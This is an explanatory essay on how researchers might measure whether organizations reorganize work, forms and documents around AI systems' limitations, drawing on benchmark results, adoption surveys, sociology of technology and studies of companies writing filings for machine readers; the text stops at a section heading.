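# Measuring whether human institutions are reorganizing around AI systems' limitations

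## What it means to reorganize around a model's limits

Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) usually change some of their working habits. Some changes take advantage of what the software does well. Others make up for what it cannot do reliably, which creates extra work for someone, often an employee or a customer. This second kind of change leaves traces in documents, software projects, office records and labor surveys, and researchers can try to count them.

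Forecasters care about the count of these reorganizations because it bears on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their participation. If people already rearrange institutions to suit AI that is still unreliable, that is some evidence of how they would respond to better AI.

### An invented claims office

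Suppose an insurance company handles claims for dented cars and flooded kitchens. For years, claimants have written letters in their own words, and clerks have read them. The company then buys an AI model to read the letters and draft decisions. The model sometimes mistakes the date on a letter for the date of the accident, or misses a sentence on the second page saying that the other driver has already paid. After some months, the claims manager replaces the letters with a fixed form that has boxes for the date of the accident and any money already received, and a menu of types of damage.

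The form is an accommodation, meaning a change in how people write, work or decide that makes up for something a model cannot do reliably. Claimants do most of the extra work. A woman whose kitchen flooded because her neighbor's builder cut through a pipe has to work out which item on the form's menu describes that, and if she phones to ask, a clerk has to spend time on it too.

Now suppose the manager finds that the model can compare each new claim with every claim the company has paid in ten years, which no clerk has time to do. She adds boxes for serial numbers and repair histories to improve the comparison. This is capability use, a change people make to exploit something a model does well. From outside, it looks just like the accommodation, because in both cases customers have more boxes to fill in after the office buys a model. A researcher who counted boxes would count both as the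 same kind of change, and this resemblance causes most of the difficulty in measuring accommodation.

Many changes both work around a model's limits and make use of its abilities. If the new form is a web page, its fixed boxes replace the prose that the model misreads, and the page also lets the model ask a follow-up question before the claimant logs off, which was impossible by post. If the model read letters perfectly, the manager would presumably drop the boxes and keep the page. The change may also have little to do with the model. Insurers used fixed forms long before they had language models, because the forms also suit clerks and databases, and the manager may have wanted one for years.

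### Models, agents and their limits

The model in this example is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and images to produce an output from an input, such as a summary from a letter. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The claims office would have an agent if the software looked up the policy, emailed the garage for an invoice and entered the payment without a clerk starting each step.

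The limits that lead to accommodation are mostly ordinary. A model works from its input and what it learned in training. If the photograph of the dented door is in a different computer system, the model drafts its decision without the photograph. An agent can search for it, but only where someone has given the agent access. Much of what office staff know is not in any computer system. An experienced clerk knows that one local garage dates its invoices a month late, but nobody wrote that down because the clerk's colleagues knew it too. Software cannot use that fact until someone does the work of recording it, and the resulting note is an accommodation.

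The usual test scores don't show how unreliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then worked out how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for sixteen right answers out of sixteen. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

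Most of the drop comes from compounding across the four variants in each family. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the variants were independent, its chance of passing all four variants in a family would be 0.938⁴, or about 77.4%. The measured figure was only slightly higher, at 80.5%, so a failure on one question did little to predict a failure on a close variant.

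A manager who knew that her model failed on every letter about hail could send those letters to a clerk. When failures scatter across cases that look alike, she has to have someone check everything or change what goes into the model, which is why the letter was replaced with a form. However, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and people can in principle learn to recognize such cases. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

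Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra computation did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, also found that models struggle with images. The first eight models it tested all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items on each of three runs, and the same 37% of the items on recognizing text. Even after the newer GPT-6 Astra was added, the best score on text recognition was only 45.3%. An office that gives its model scans of handwritten letters is relying on a similar ability.

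The 86% can't be applied to insurance letters, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed at least once. Individual human raters, who each answered a question once, got 90.8% of the final set's original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But people and models tend to make mistakes on different types of question. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, where models did worst, and human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 question types. An office's existing checks developed in response to clerks' mistakes, so they may catch few of a model's mistakes even if the model makes fewer of them. That possibility is enough reason for a manager to rearrange the work.

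Limits of this kind also go out of date. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that the best of six models solved 10.6% of a set of visual tasks on which three people averaged 96.1%. All six models have since had successors. A record of an accommodation therefore needs to include which model the office was using, and when.

### Why adoption figures do not answer the question

AI is now common at work, though daily use is not. As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's running results, *Artificial Intelligence*. For businesses, the main source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large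 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied charts the survey's results.

Other surveys give very different rates, largely because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the same Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which compares three surveys, notes that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI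 technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) uses payment records and found that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots both series. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and nobody can tell from the survey how much of that rise came from the new question. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again, and it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI".

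Even if everyone agreed on the adoption rate, it would not measure accommodation. The Census Bureau's core question on AI allows the answers yes, no and do not know. The claims office that replaced its letters with a form would answer yes, and so would an office that bought the same model, kept its letters and tolerated the errors.

Surveys that ask about AI's effects come closer to measuring reorganization. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organizations that had implemented AI reported a positive effect on their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organization. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. These answers are evidence against the claim that AI has already remade most workplaces.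 They are much weaker evidence about whether workplaces have accommodated AI's limitations, because an accommodation can be as small as a new form. A clerk who spends ten minutes a day correcting dates that an AI got wrong probably wouldn't say that AI had transformed her office, and her employer's headcount would stay the same.

It also matters whom the survey reaches. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users of AI report spending less time searching and writing, and that most report no change in mental effort. The saved time seems to come from using AI's capabilities, and the steady effort suggests that most users have not taken on much extra work themselves. But a survey of employees leaves out customers like the woman with the flooded kitchen. If an office shifts the extra work caused by a model's limits onto its customers, its staff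 can truthfully report that their own work has become easier.

### What to measure instead

Researchers can't observe an accommodation directly, because whether a change counts as one depends on the reason for it. They have to infer it from indicators they can observe. Possible indicators include changes in documents, workflows and decisions. In the claims office, the form is a change to a document. The workflow has changed if a clerk now types the contents of old letters into the form before the model runs. Decisions, which matter more to claimants than the form's layout, have changed if the office starts to refuse claims that fit no item on the menu but that a clerk would once have paid.

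For all of these a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the model. The standard tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a group that was not. Take two neighboring towns, each with its own application form for building permits. One town begins to sort applications with a model, and over the next year its form grows from 18 boxes to 30. The other town uses no model, and its form grows from 22 boxes to 27, because a new national fire code demands more detail from everyone. The estimate is

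(30 − 18) − (27 − 22) = 12 − 5 = 7 boxes.

Someone who looked only at the first town would have attributed all 12 new boxes to the model, although the fire code explains five of them. Comparing the two forms only at the end of the year would have given a difference of 3 boxes, because the forms had different numbers of boxes at the start.

The estimate of 7 assumes that the first town would also have added five boxes without a model. That assumption fails if the towns that buy models are the ones that were already moving their paperwork online. A researcher can check by comparing how the two forms changed in the years before the purchase. The comparison town also has to be free of the model's influence, and such towns are becoming harder to find now that half of US employees use AI at least occasionally. Even a sound estimate doesn't explain why the town added the seven boxes. The town may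 have added them because the model misread applicants' descriptions of their plans, or because the model could check a drainage plan against a flood map once it had the plot number. To find out which, someone has to look at what applicants must enter in the boxes and talk to the people who added them.

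## Deciding what counts: ideas from the sociology of technology

Talking to the people who made a change helps only if the researcher knows what to ask. Sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers studied how people adjust to machines long before language models existed. They wrote about photocopiers, forests and multiple-choice tests and seldom counted anything, but each noticed a kind of adjustment that a researcher could easily miss when measuring.

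### Where people adjust

The easiest adjustments to see are in a machine's surroundings. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Floridi (2011) gave the dishwasher as an example of a machine that comes with its envelope. Plates sit in racks inside a closed box, so the machine can clean them without a person's skill at the sink. Floridi argued that people had been "enveloping" the wider world in the same way. He thought driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because the vehicles had become more intelligent. He offered no measurements, and anyone testing the claim would have to separate changes to roads and maps from improvements in software. Researchers can look for things that people add to a place or a database because a machine needs them, though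 people had managed without them, such as a barcode on every shelf of a stockroom.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described officials doing something similar for their own benefit. In his best-known example, German foresters from the late eighteenth century onward wanted to predict timber yields, so they cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, which they could count and tabulate. The first plantings grew well, but later ones grew badly, partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott's word for what the officials wanted was "legibility", and OpenAI now uses "agent legibility" for software projects that coding agents can easily read. A measurer following Scott would look for cases where people alter a thing to match the record of it, and would ask what was lost because the record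 left it out. Since the foresters sought legibility without computers, an office that becomes more legible after buying a model may not have done so because of the model.

Other adjustments happen when somebody tries to use the machine. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, Akrich (1992) uses the word "script" for the predictions about the world that designers build into an object, including who will use it and what those people can do. One example is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for developing countries. To keep buyers from damaging it, the engineers used nonstandard plugs and wires of fixed length. Their script did not account for buyers whose rooms were too big for the wires, or for local electricians who could have helped. In an office, many rejected entries and half-finished forms, or a business in filling them out for other people, are signs that the real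 users differ from the expected ones.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, argued that people work out what to do from the situation in front of them, and that plans come out of this activity. Many cognitive scientists then thought that people act by carrying out plans. The case study uses videotapes of people trying a photocopier for the first time. The copier's help system inferred each user's plan from the few actions it could detect, then used that inference to interpret whatever the user did next. When someone made a mistake that the copier couldn't detect, it displayed instructions for the wrong situation. People may be adapting to an AI system's limitations in a similar setting if they take a step only to tell the system something it can't detect, as when a clerk ticks "photo received" with the photo on her desk.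 Suchman's work is also a reason to distrust official procedures as evidence, because staff improvise around them.

Some adjustments leave no trace in the surroundings or the paperwork. In *Artificial experts*, the sociologist Collins (1990) argued that machines are limited because nobody can put into symbols everything that a community knows. People fill the gap with what he calls repair. His example, retold in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (2021), is a man 69 inches tall who uses a calculator to multiply by 2.54 and gets a height of 175.26 centimeters. No one's height is steady to a tenth of a millimeter, so the man takes the answer to be 175 without noticing that he has corrected anything. In a 2013 abstract reproduced on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Collins compared computers to replacement hearts, which don't do quite the same job as the original,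 so the rest of the body has to compensate.

Machines are much worse at repairing what people give them. *Computer says* (Timms, 2018), a review of one of Collins's later books, mentions an airline ticket system that did not recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. A traveler will remember that failure and can report it in a survey, but won't remember rounding 175.26. To find repairs that people forget, a researcher has to compare the machine's output with what people went on to use, for instance by checking a model's drafts against the letters an office sent.

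Collins's idea of repair has held up better than his examples of what machines can't do. In a 2021 article, he wrote that a machine could not reliably translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French, because the pronoun's gender depends on which object was too small. Before the article appeared, a colleague told him that machines were already solving about 90% of such puzzles. By the time of *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins accepted that language models pick up language in a much more human way than older programs did. He had also begun to worry that models would socialize people to align with them.

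In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". An accommodation changes how people pursue a goal, whereas reverse adaptation changes the goal itself. One of Winner's examples is the computer-scored college entrance test, which registers only what a student can express as pencil marks on a sheet. High-school seniors spent much of their time practicing for it, and an official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. The claims office would show reverse adaptation if it began to judge its clerks by how many claims the model could process without help. Someone measuring reverse adaptation can look for it in targets, bonuses and job descriptions.

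Winner also noticed that engineers described such redesign openly. He quotes a study of computers in management in which a good systems analyst reshapes a firm's work into a "computer-oriented information flow". A project document that describes a change in these terms is unusually good evidence because it includes the reason.

### The case that people shape machines

Winner wrote that people want, decide and act at every step, and he did not think machines run society by themselves. He also conceded that markets influence what inventors produce. Other scholars still thought writers like him overstated technology's influence on society.

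Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case in a 1984 article on the history of the bicycle. Young men enjoyed the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and risky, while many other people thought it was dangerous. Inventors responded to both groups, and the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle won only after enough people in these groups had accepted it. Air-filled tires were first sold to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem. Those cyclists changed their minds about the tires when bicycles fitted with them began winning races. Wanda Orlikowski, who studies organizations, made a related argument in 2000 about Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents. Customer-support staff at a software company used it to pool their solutions to customers' problems. At a consulting firm with different incentives, where colleagues competed for promotion, most people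 shared little through the same program.

Akrich thought that this school, social constructivism, went too far because it denied the "obduracy" of objects. Brey (2005) discusses a good test case, the heavy weight that some hotels attach to room keys so that guests will leave the keys at the desk. The weight changes what guests do, but it is also true, as a constructivist would reply, that the hotelier put it there. A researcher can count accommodations without choosing between these explanations, because the definition requires only that a change makes up for a model's limit, even if people choose the change freely.

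The dispute matters more for prediction. Suppose twenty insurers buy the same model in the same year. If nearly all of them replace letters with forms, regardless of their local rules and customers, the model's limits probably explain most of the change. If some introduce forms, others hire people to check the output and a few cancel the contract, the institutions have more influence on the outcome, especially if their choices vary with a factor such as the strength of the staff union. It would also help to see what happens when an insurer switches to a model with different weaknesses. And if the vendor fixes the model because clients complain, the technology has adjusted.

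### A four-question coding rule

In social research, coding means sorting records into categories by written rules. These ideas suggest four questions for coding each change. Every answer needs evidence, and "unclear" is always allowed.

1. Which limit does the change make up for? The coder names the model, the date and the part of the task that the model does unreliably, and cites something like an error log or an interview.
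2. Who bears the cost? It may be staff, clients or outsiders, and an estimate in minutes or money is better than a label.
3. Do human readers or clients gain or lose? A plain summary at the top of a long document may help people as much as it helps a model.
4. Would people keep the change if the limit vanished? The coder answers as if going back to the old way would cost nothing.

If nobody can name a limit, the change isn't an accommodation, however inconvenient it is. If there is a limit and people would drop the change if the limit went away, the change is an accommodation. If they would keep the change anyway, it is mixed, and the coder should try to split it into parts. The answers about cost and about readers distinguish a harmless accommodation from one that a forecaster might worry about, but they don't affect the category.

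The last question requires a prediction, which researchers can later check with an upgrade test by seeing whether people drop the change when a better model arrives. Without the condition about free return, an accommodation that has become too hard to remove (lock-in) would look like an improvement.

### Bank checks and Palm's Graffiti

In the 1950s, American banks struggled to process a fast-growing number of checks. The machines of the time could not read handwriting and were unreliable with ordinary print. The banks settled on printing oddly shaped numerals in magnetic ink along the bottom of each check. Each numeral produced a distinct signal as it passed a magnetic reader, even under a stamp or a scribble.

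The magnetic-ink numerals on checks made up for the machines' poor reading. The extra work fell mainly on printers, who had to meet strict tolerances, and on bank clerks, who typed the amount of each check in magnetic ink because the machines could not read the customer's writing. People could still read the numerals, so they lost little. If switching back were free, a bank whose cameras read ordinary print would have no use for magnetic ink, so the numerals count as an accommodation. They are still on checks today because printers and sorting machines follow the same standard.

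Account numbers need to be coded separately from the other changes that made checks machine-readable. Many bookkeepers had filed checks by customers' names, and the new machines needed numbers. But numbers also distinguish two customers called John Smith, so a bank would keep them no matter how well its machines could read.

Graffiti was the alphabet of the Palm Pilot, a pocket computer that went on sale in 1996. Apple's Newton, released three years earlier, was designed to recognize ordinary handwriting, and its mistakes became a national joke. Palm asked its customers to change their handwriting instead. They drew nearly every letter as a single stroke, so that an A had no crossbar, and they wrote letters and digits in separate areas of the screen. The limit was that the device could not reliably recognize natural handwriting. Users had to learn the strokes, but the text was no harder for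 other people to read, because the device turned the strokes into type. Graffiti was mostly an accommodation, because most people would presumably have gone back to ordinary letters if the device could read them, though a few might have kept the strokes because they were quick to write.

Constructivists could also cite this case in support of their view. Buyers had seen a machine designed to adapt to them, but many preferred one that worked once they adapted to it. They made that effort for their own benefit. A customer whose bank changed its checks had no such choice, which is a reason to record who decided on a change as well as who bears the burden of it.

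### Small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on Suchman and Orlikowski to study present-day tools. The researchers, who work at Microsoft Research Africa, interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses between July and October 2023. All of them used generative AI for work at least three times a week. Some had gained a lot from it. A financial consultant said tasks that used to take two hours now took 30 or 40 minutes.

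Much of the effort, however, went into what the researchers call release work, which means making a draft defensible before it goes to a client. Drafting itself was rarely the hard part. A sales manager clicked on the links an AI tool had given as sources and found that they led to error pages. The answer seemed right, but the manager still had to look for real sources in case a client asked. By the four-question rule, this is an accommodation. The limit is unreliable citation, the worker does the extra work, the client gets a better-supported document, and nobody would look for substitute sources if the tool had supplied real ones.

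A law firm in the study is harder to code. Its librarian checks legislation against the official gazette to make sure parliament hasn't amended it. The researchers call this an established practice, and it doesn't count if it predates the firm's use of AI. The partner's instruction to treat AI output only as a starting point and then go back to the statutes does count.

Some workers in the interviews also changed how they speak or write. AI tools mishandled African languages, names and accents, which the researchers class with other failures of local knowledge as "context misfit". In response, these workers avoided mixing languages or switched to English. The tools' limitation is clear here, and the workers bear at least part of the burden. Clients may lose something too if the English reaches them. The head of an outdoor recreation company instead gave up a speech tool after paying for it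 for a month and finding that it handled names like London and Everest better than local ones. Refusals like this support Orlikowski's side of the argument, and a study that looks only at current users of a tool will miss many of them.

Careful coders would disagree about other cases. One business consultant reworded AI drafts so that readers couldn't easily tell AI had written them. The rewording made up for a limitation of the AI if the drafts sounded wooden. But if clients simply disapprove of AI, the consultant might keep rewording drafts even from a better model.

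The study by Abdulhamid and colleagues is good evidence that these accommodations existed and a useful source of categories, but it wasn't designed to measure how common they were and can't be used to estimate that. The researchers recruited only regular users and interviewed them in English, so they may have missed problems that arise when people work in other languages. The participants were also using 2023 tools.

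### Whether every tool demands adaptation

A skeptic could object that people adapt to all their tools. Drivers learn to steer and to work a clutch. If both are accommodations, the concept covers everything people do with objects, and we can't learn anything about AI from it.

Working the clutch is a fair example of an accommodation to a machine. Drivers do it because the engine cannot stay connected to the wheels when the car stops, and most stopped doing it once they had automatic gearboxes. Steering was different because, for most of the car's history, nobody expected the machine to choose its own path. It became something like an accommodation when manufacturers began selling cars with automatic steering and drivers had to keep their hands near the wheel in case it failed. A limit therefore counts only when people have given the machine a task and it does part of that task unreliably.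 This excludes a lot, including the effort of learning to use a tool that works.

The skeptic is right that accommodations are ordinary and that finding one proves very little. People also accommodate human clerks, by printing in block capitals or visiting during office hours, and a model can make some of that unnecessary. A claimant who writes poor English may once have needed a cousin to write her letter. If the insurer's model can read her own language, she can write it herself. A fair count includes the accommodations that end when a model arrives, the new ones that begin, and who benefits from each.

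### Checking that two coders agree

Two people who apply the rule to the same records will sometimes disagree, and a count is hard to interpret without knowing how often. Usually, both practice on a small batch, discuss their differences and tighten the written instructions, then code a fresh sample separately. A fixed list of limits makes agreement easier on the first question. *More problems of large language models*, which builds on Collins's 2024 article, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and would be a reasonable place to start.

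The share of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 30 of 100 changes as accommodations, and 20 of these are the same changes. Both reject 60 others, so they agree on 80 of the 100. If they labeled changes at random at those rates, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

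The correction matters most when accommodations are rare. If two coders each label 5 of 100 changes as accommodations, but only one change is on both lists, they still agree on 92 of the 100. Kappa is about 0.16, which better reflects how rarely they identified the same accommodation. Researchers should calculate it for each of the four questions separately. Agreement will probably be lowest on whether people would keep the change, since that answer is partly a guess.

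Abdulhamid and colleagues resolved their disagreements by discussion and did not calculate an agreement coefficient. That suits a study that aims to find out what kinds of practice exist. A study that reports a rate needs its two coders to work separately first, because after a discussion nobody can tell whether they read the evidence the same way or one persuaded the other.

If two coders both assume that every new form exists for the model's benefit, their kappa will be high but their count will be wrong. For part of the sample, someone should therefore ask the people who made the changes why they made them, and compare their reasons with the coders' answers. The coding sheet also needs blank space for observations its questions don't cover. Winner once answered a survey that asked whether his gas company's employees were prompt and courteous, but it had no space for his strongest opinion,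 which was about the private ownership of utilities.

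## Measuring documents written for machine readers

Interviews can establish why one office changed its forms, but they are impractical across ten thousand companies. At that scale, researchers look at which documents changed and when, and infer the reasons from that. The most careful work of this kind examines the reports that US companies file with their regulator, and it provides fairly good evidence about cause. Counts of llms.txt, a file that summarizes a website for AI models, cover far more organizations but provide little evidence about why a site has the file.

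### Counting the programs that read company reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020; final version 2023) asked whether companies prepare these reports differently when they expect computer programs to read them. Most of these programs were far simpler than today's language models. Investors used them to pull numbers from tables and count positive and negative words.

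No record shows which programs read which reports, so the researchers used downloads as a proxy. From 2003 to mid-2017, the SEC's public log recorded each request for a report and the internet address it came from. The researchers classed an address as a machine on any day it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies, and they also counted requests labeled in the log as coming from web crawlers. They included only downloads in the first week after a report appeared. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

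A program can download a report without anyone using the contents, so Cao and colleagues treat the number of machine downloads as an upper bound on machine readers. To check the measure, they traced the busiest IP addresses to investment firms. Five of the top ten firms were hedge funds that trade by computer model, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, as one would expect if the downloads reflect machine reading. But the top 20 firms together made only about 2.5 million machine downloads from 2004 to 2016, while machines of all kinds made 165 million in 2016 alone. Most of the traffic came from elsewhere, and some of it may have been unrelated to investing.

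An easily processed report might attract more programs, so using its own downloads to measure readership could confuse cause and effect. The researchers instead measured expected readership, using machine downloads of the same company's reports over the previous four quarters.

### Changes to format

Cao and colleagues scored each report's machine readability by averaging five features. Three concern how easily a program can separate tables from text, extract numbers and identify the parts of a table. The other two are whether the report is complete without outside exhibits and how many of its characters belong to a standard set. A 2005 report by the restaurant chain Applebee's scored low. It had a table with no tags marking its start and end, and it referred to more than ten separate exhibits. A 2012 report by the Bank of Hawaii scored high because it had tags for every table, row and cell.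 The excerpts from the two reports look much alike to a person viewing them in a web browser.

The main result is that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in expected machine downloads went with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. The figure can be checked against the paper's own tables. The score rose by 0.078 for each unit of machine downloads, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviations were 1.763 for downloads and 0.584 for the score, so

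0.078 × 1.763 / 0.584 ≈ 0.24.

On that scale, one standard deviation is nearly a sixfold increase in downloads. The estimate compares each company with itself over time, after removing changes common to all companies in a given year. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates as low as 0.18.

Downloads by people had no clear relationship with the overall score. They should have predicted readability too if companies tidied up their reports whenever they became more popular with investors. The researchers also tried a measure that companies could hardly influence, the supply of information-technology graduates in the states where their investors were based, and found a smaller effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

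Readability may also have changed because of an SEC rule, phased in between 2009 and 2011, that requires companies to supply their financial statements in a tagged format that software can read as well. Removing the change common to all companies each year accounts for much of the rule's effect, but not all of it if the rule reached heavily downloaded companies sooner. The timing also doesn't quite fit the theory, because average readability climbed steeply until 2008 and leveled off around 2011, while machine downloads kept growing. Perhaps most companies had made the easy changes by then.

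Tagging a table is a good candidate for an accommodation under the four-question rule. The tags address a limit of programs at the time, which had trouble recognizing a table from its layout. The company pays for the tagging, and human readers see little difference. It is less certain that companies would drop the tags if programs no longer needed them, because tags may also help a company's own software.

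Human investors may still lose from machine reading in general. After a report appeared, the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the stock widened more when the company had more expected machine readers. For each standard deviation increase in expected machine readers, the gap widened by an extra 0.14 percentage points, or about 19% of the median gap, and anyone who trades pays that extra amount. Cao and colleagues think dealers were protecting themselves against traders whose programs had already processed the report. However, the gap did not widen significantly more for reports that were easier for machines to read, so there is little reason to blame the formatting.

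### Changes to tone

Companies can also choose words that a program will score favorably. To test for this, Cao and colleagues used the 2011 publication of a list of words that are negative in financial writing, compiled by the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald. Researchers had previously relied on a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard, which counts "liability" as negative even though every balance sheet has liabilities. Loughran and McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words usually aren't negative in finance. Their list became a standard tool for programs that score the tone of company reports.

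If companies were writing for those programs, they should have used fewer words from the new list after 2011, with the largest drop among companies with many machine readers. The prediction held in a difference-in-differences test. For each standard deviation of expected machine downloads, the listed words' share of a report's text fell by an additional 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points. That is about 10 fewer of the roughly 163 such words in a typical 10,000-word report. Before 2011, usage had followed similar trends at companies with many machine readers and those with few. Words that the Harvard dictionary counts as negative showed no matching decline.

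The effect is small, and there are other possible explanations. The words that companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring", and companies may have had fewer such events to report as they recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. The result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. Human readers are harder to rule out as an explanation, because analysts and public-relations staff could also read the new list, and the companies that attract hedge funds' programs probably also attract the funds' employees.

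Some evidence suggests that companies deliberately write for machines. The decline was larger among companies about to raise money, which had more to gain from a positive score, and smaller in industries where lawsuits were likely, since playing down bad news is riskier there. At least one executive knew about the programs and changed his speech because of them. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, received coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

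The second event was Google's release in 2018 of BERT, a language model that takes account of a word's context. The researchers used a version of BERT trained on financial text to label sentences as negative. After 2018, companies whose investors were better equipped with AI reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. This is weaker evidence than the 2011 result. The download log had ended, so the researchers had to rely on their other measures of machine readership, which were investors' AI job advertisements and the local supply of technology graduates. They also excluded 2018, and their data ended in 2019, leaving only one year after the event. Anyone can avoid the words on a list, but a company would probably have to run its drafts through a model like BERT to learn which sentences it would label negative. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of investor-relations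 departments testing drafts on algorithms, but they don't measure how many did.

Tone needs its own category in any count of accommodations. A company that avoids "misstatement" so that a program will overlook a misstatement is exploiting the program's limits to mislead investors rather than compensating for them. But a program that counts words may treat the routine "termination" of a lease as bad news, and a company that writes "end" to prevent that error is making an accommodation. Word counts can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to read a sample of the sentences and check whether the missing words had described anything bad.

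The difference matters because people also read the reworded reports. Cao and colleagues found that scores from the 2011 list predicted stock returns less well after the list was published, as one would expect if companies had learned to manage their scores. But they note that predictive signals often weaken after publication because investors start trading on them.

### Language models as readers and writers

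Investors now use language models to ask questions about company reports. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes one service, AlphaSense, that can search several years of Tesla's reports for changes in accounting policy and cite sources in its answer. Companies presumably need to adapt their reports less for such a program than for one that counts words, but it may still handle some formats better than others. According to IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026), an academic study found that annual reports published as web pages influence language models' answers more than those published as PDFs. That gives companies a reason to switch to web pages, but it doesn't show that they have. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether AI was the reason, because web pages are also easier to read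 on a phone.

Companies might also respond by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a theoretical model in which AI readers sometimes invent information. The invented information helps hide a company's silence, and it also leads investors to give real disclosures less weight, because the AI might have made them up. Both effects make silence more attractive. If the theory is right, a study of the words in company reports could miss the most important response, because it wouldn't capture what companies left out.

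Tone has become harder to measure because AI now writes some of the text companies give investors. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI at work, and an estimate that generative AI accounted for up to 4.5% of new text in company disclosures in 2024. *More Than Human*, a study of companies' conference calls with investors from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than the rest. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences about business risks, which found that AI-generated sentences rose 38% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Investors seemed to learn less from sections where AI had drafted more of the text.

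A report from 2025 might therefore sound more cheerful than one from 2015 because a model helped to write it, even if nobody considered the models that would read it. Anyone who repeated the tone study on recent reports would have to separate these causes. One approach is to compare scripted and unscripted speech. Irons found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that AI-like text increased in the prepared part of company conference calls after early 2023, but not in managers' answers to questions. If managers' answers also became more positive, AI drafting would be an unlikely explanation, and coaching of the kind Ellis received would be more plausible.

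None of these studies isolates the effect of language-model readers on format or tone. To do so, a researcher would need a new event like the publication of the 2011 word list and a new measure of readership. Download counts have become less useful because an AI service can download a report once and then use it to answer questions from thousands of investors.

### A file for models on every website

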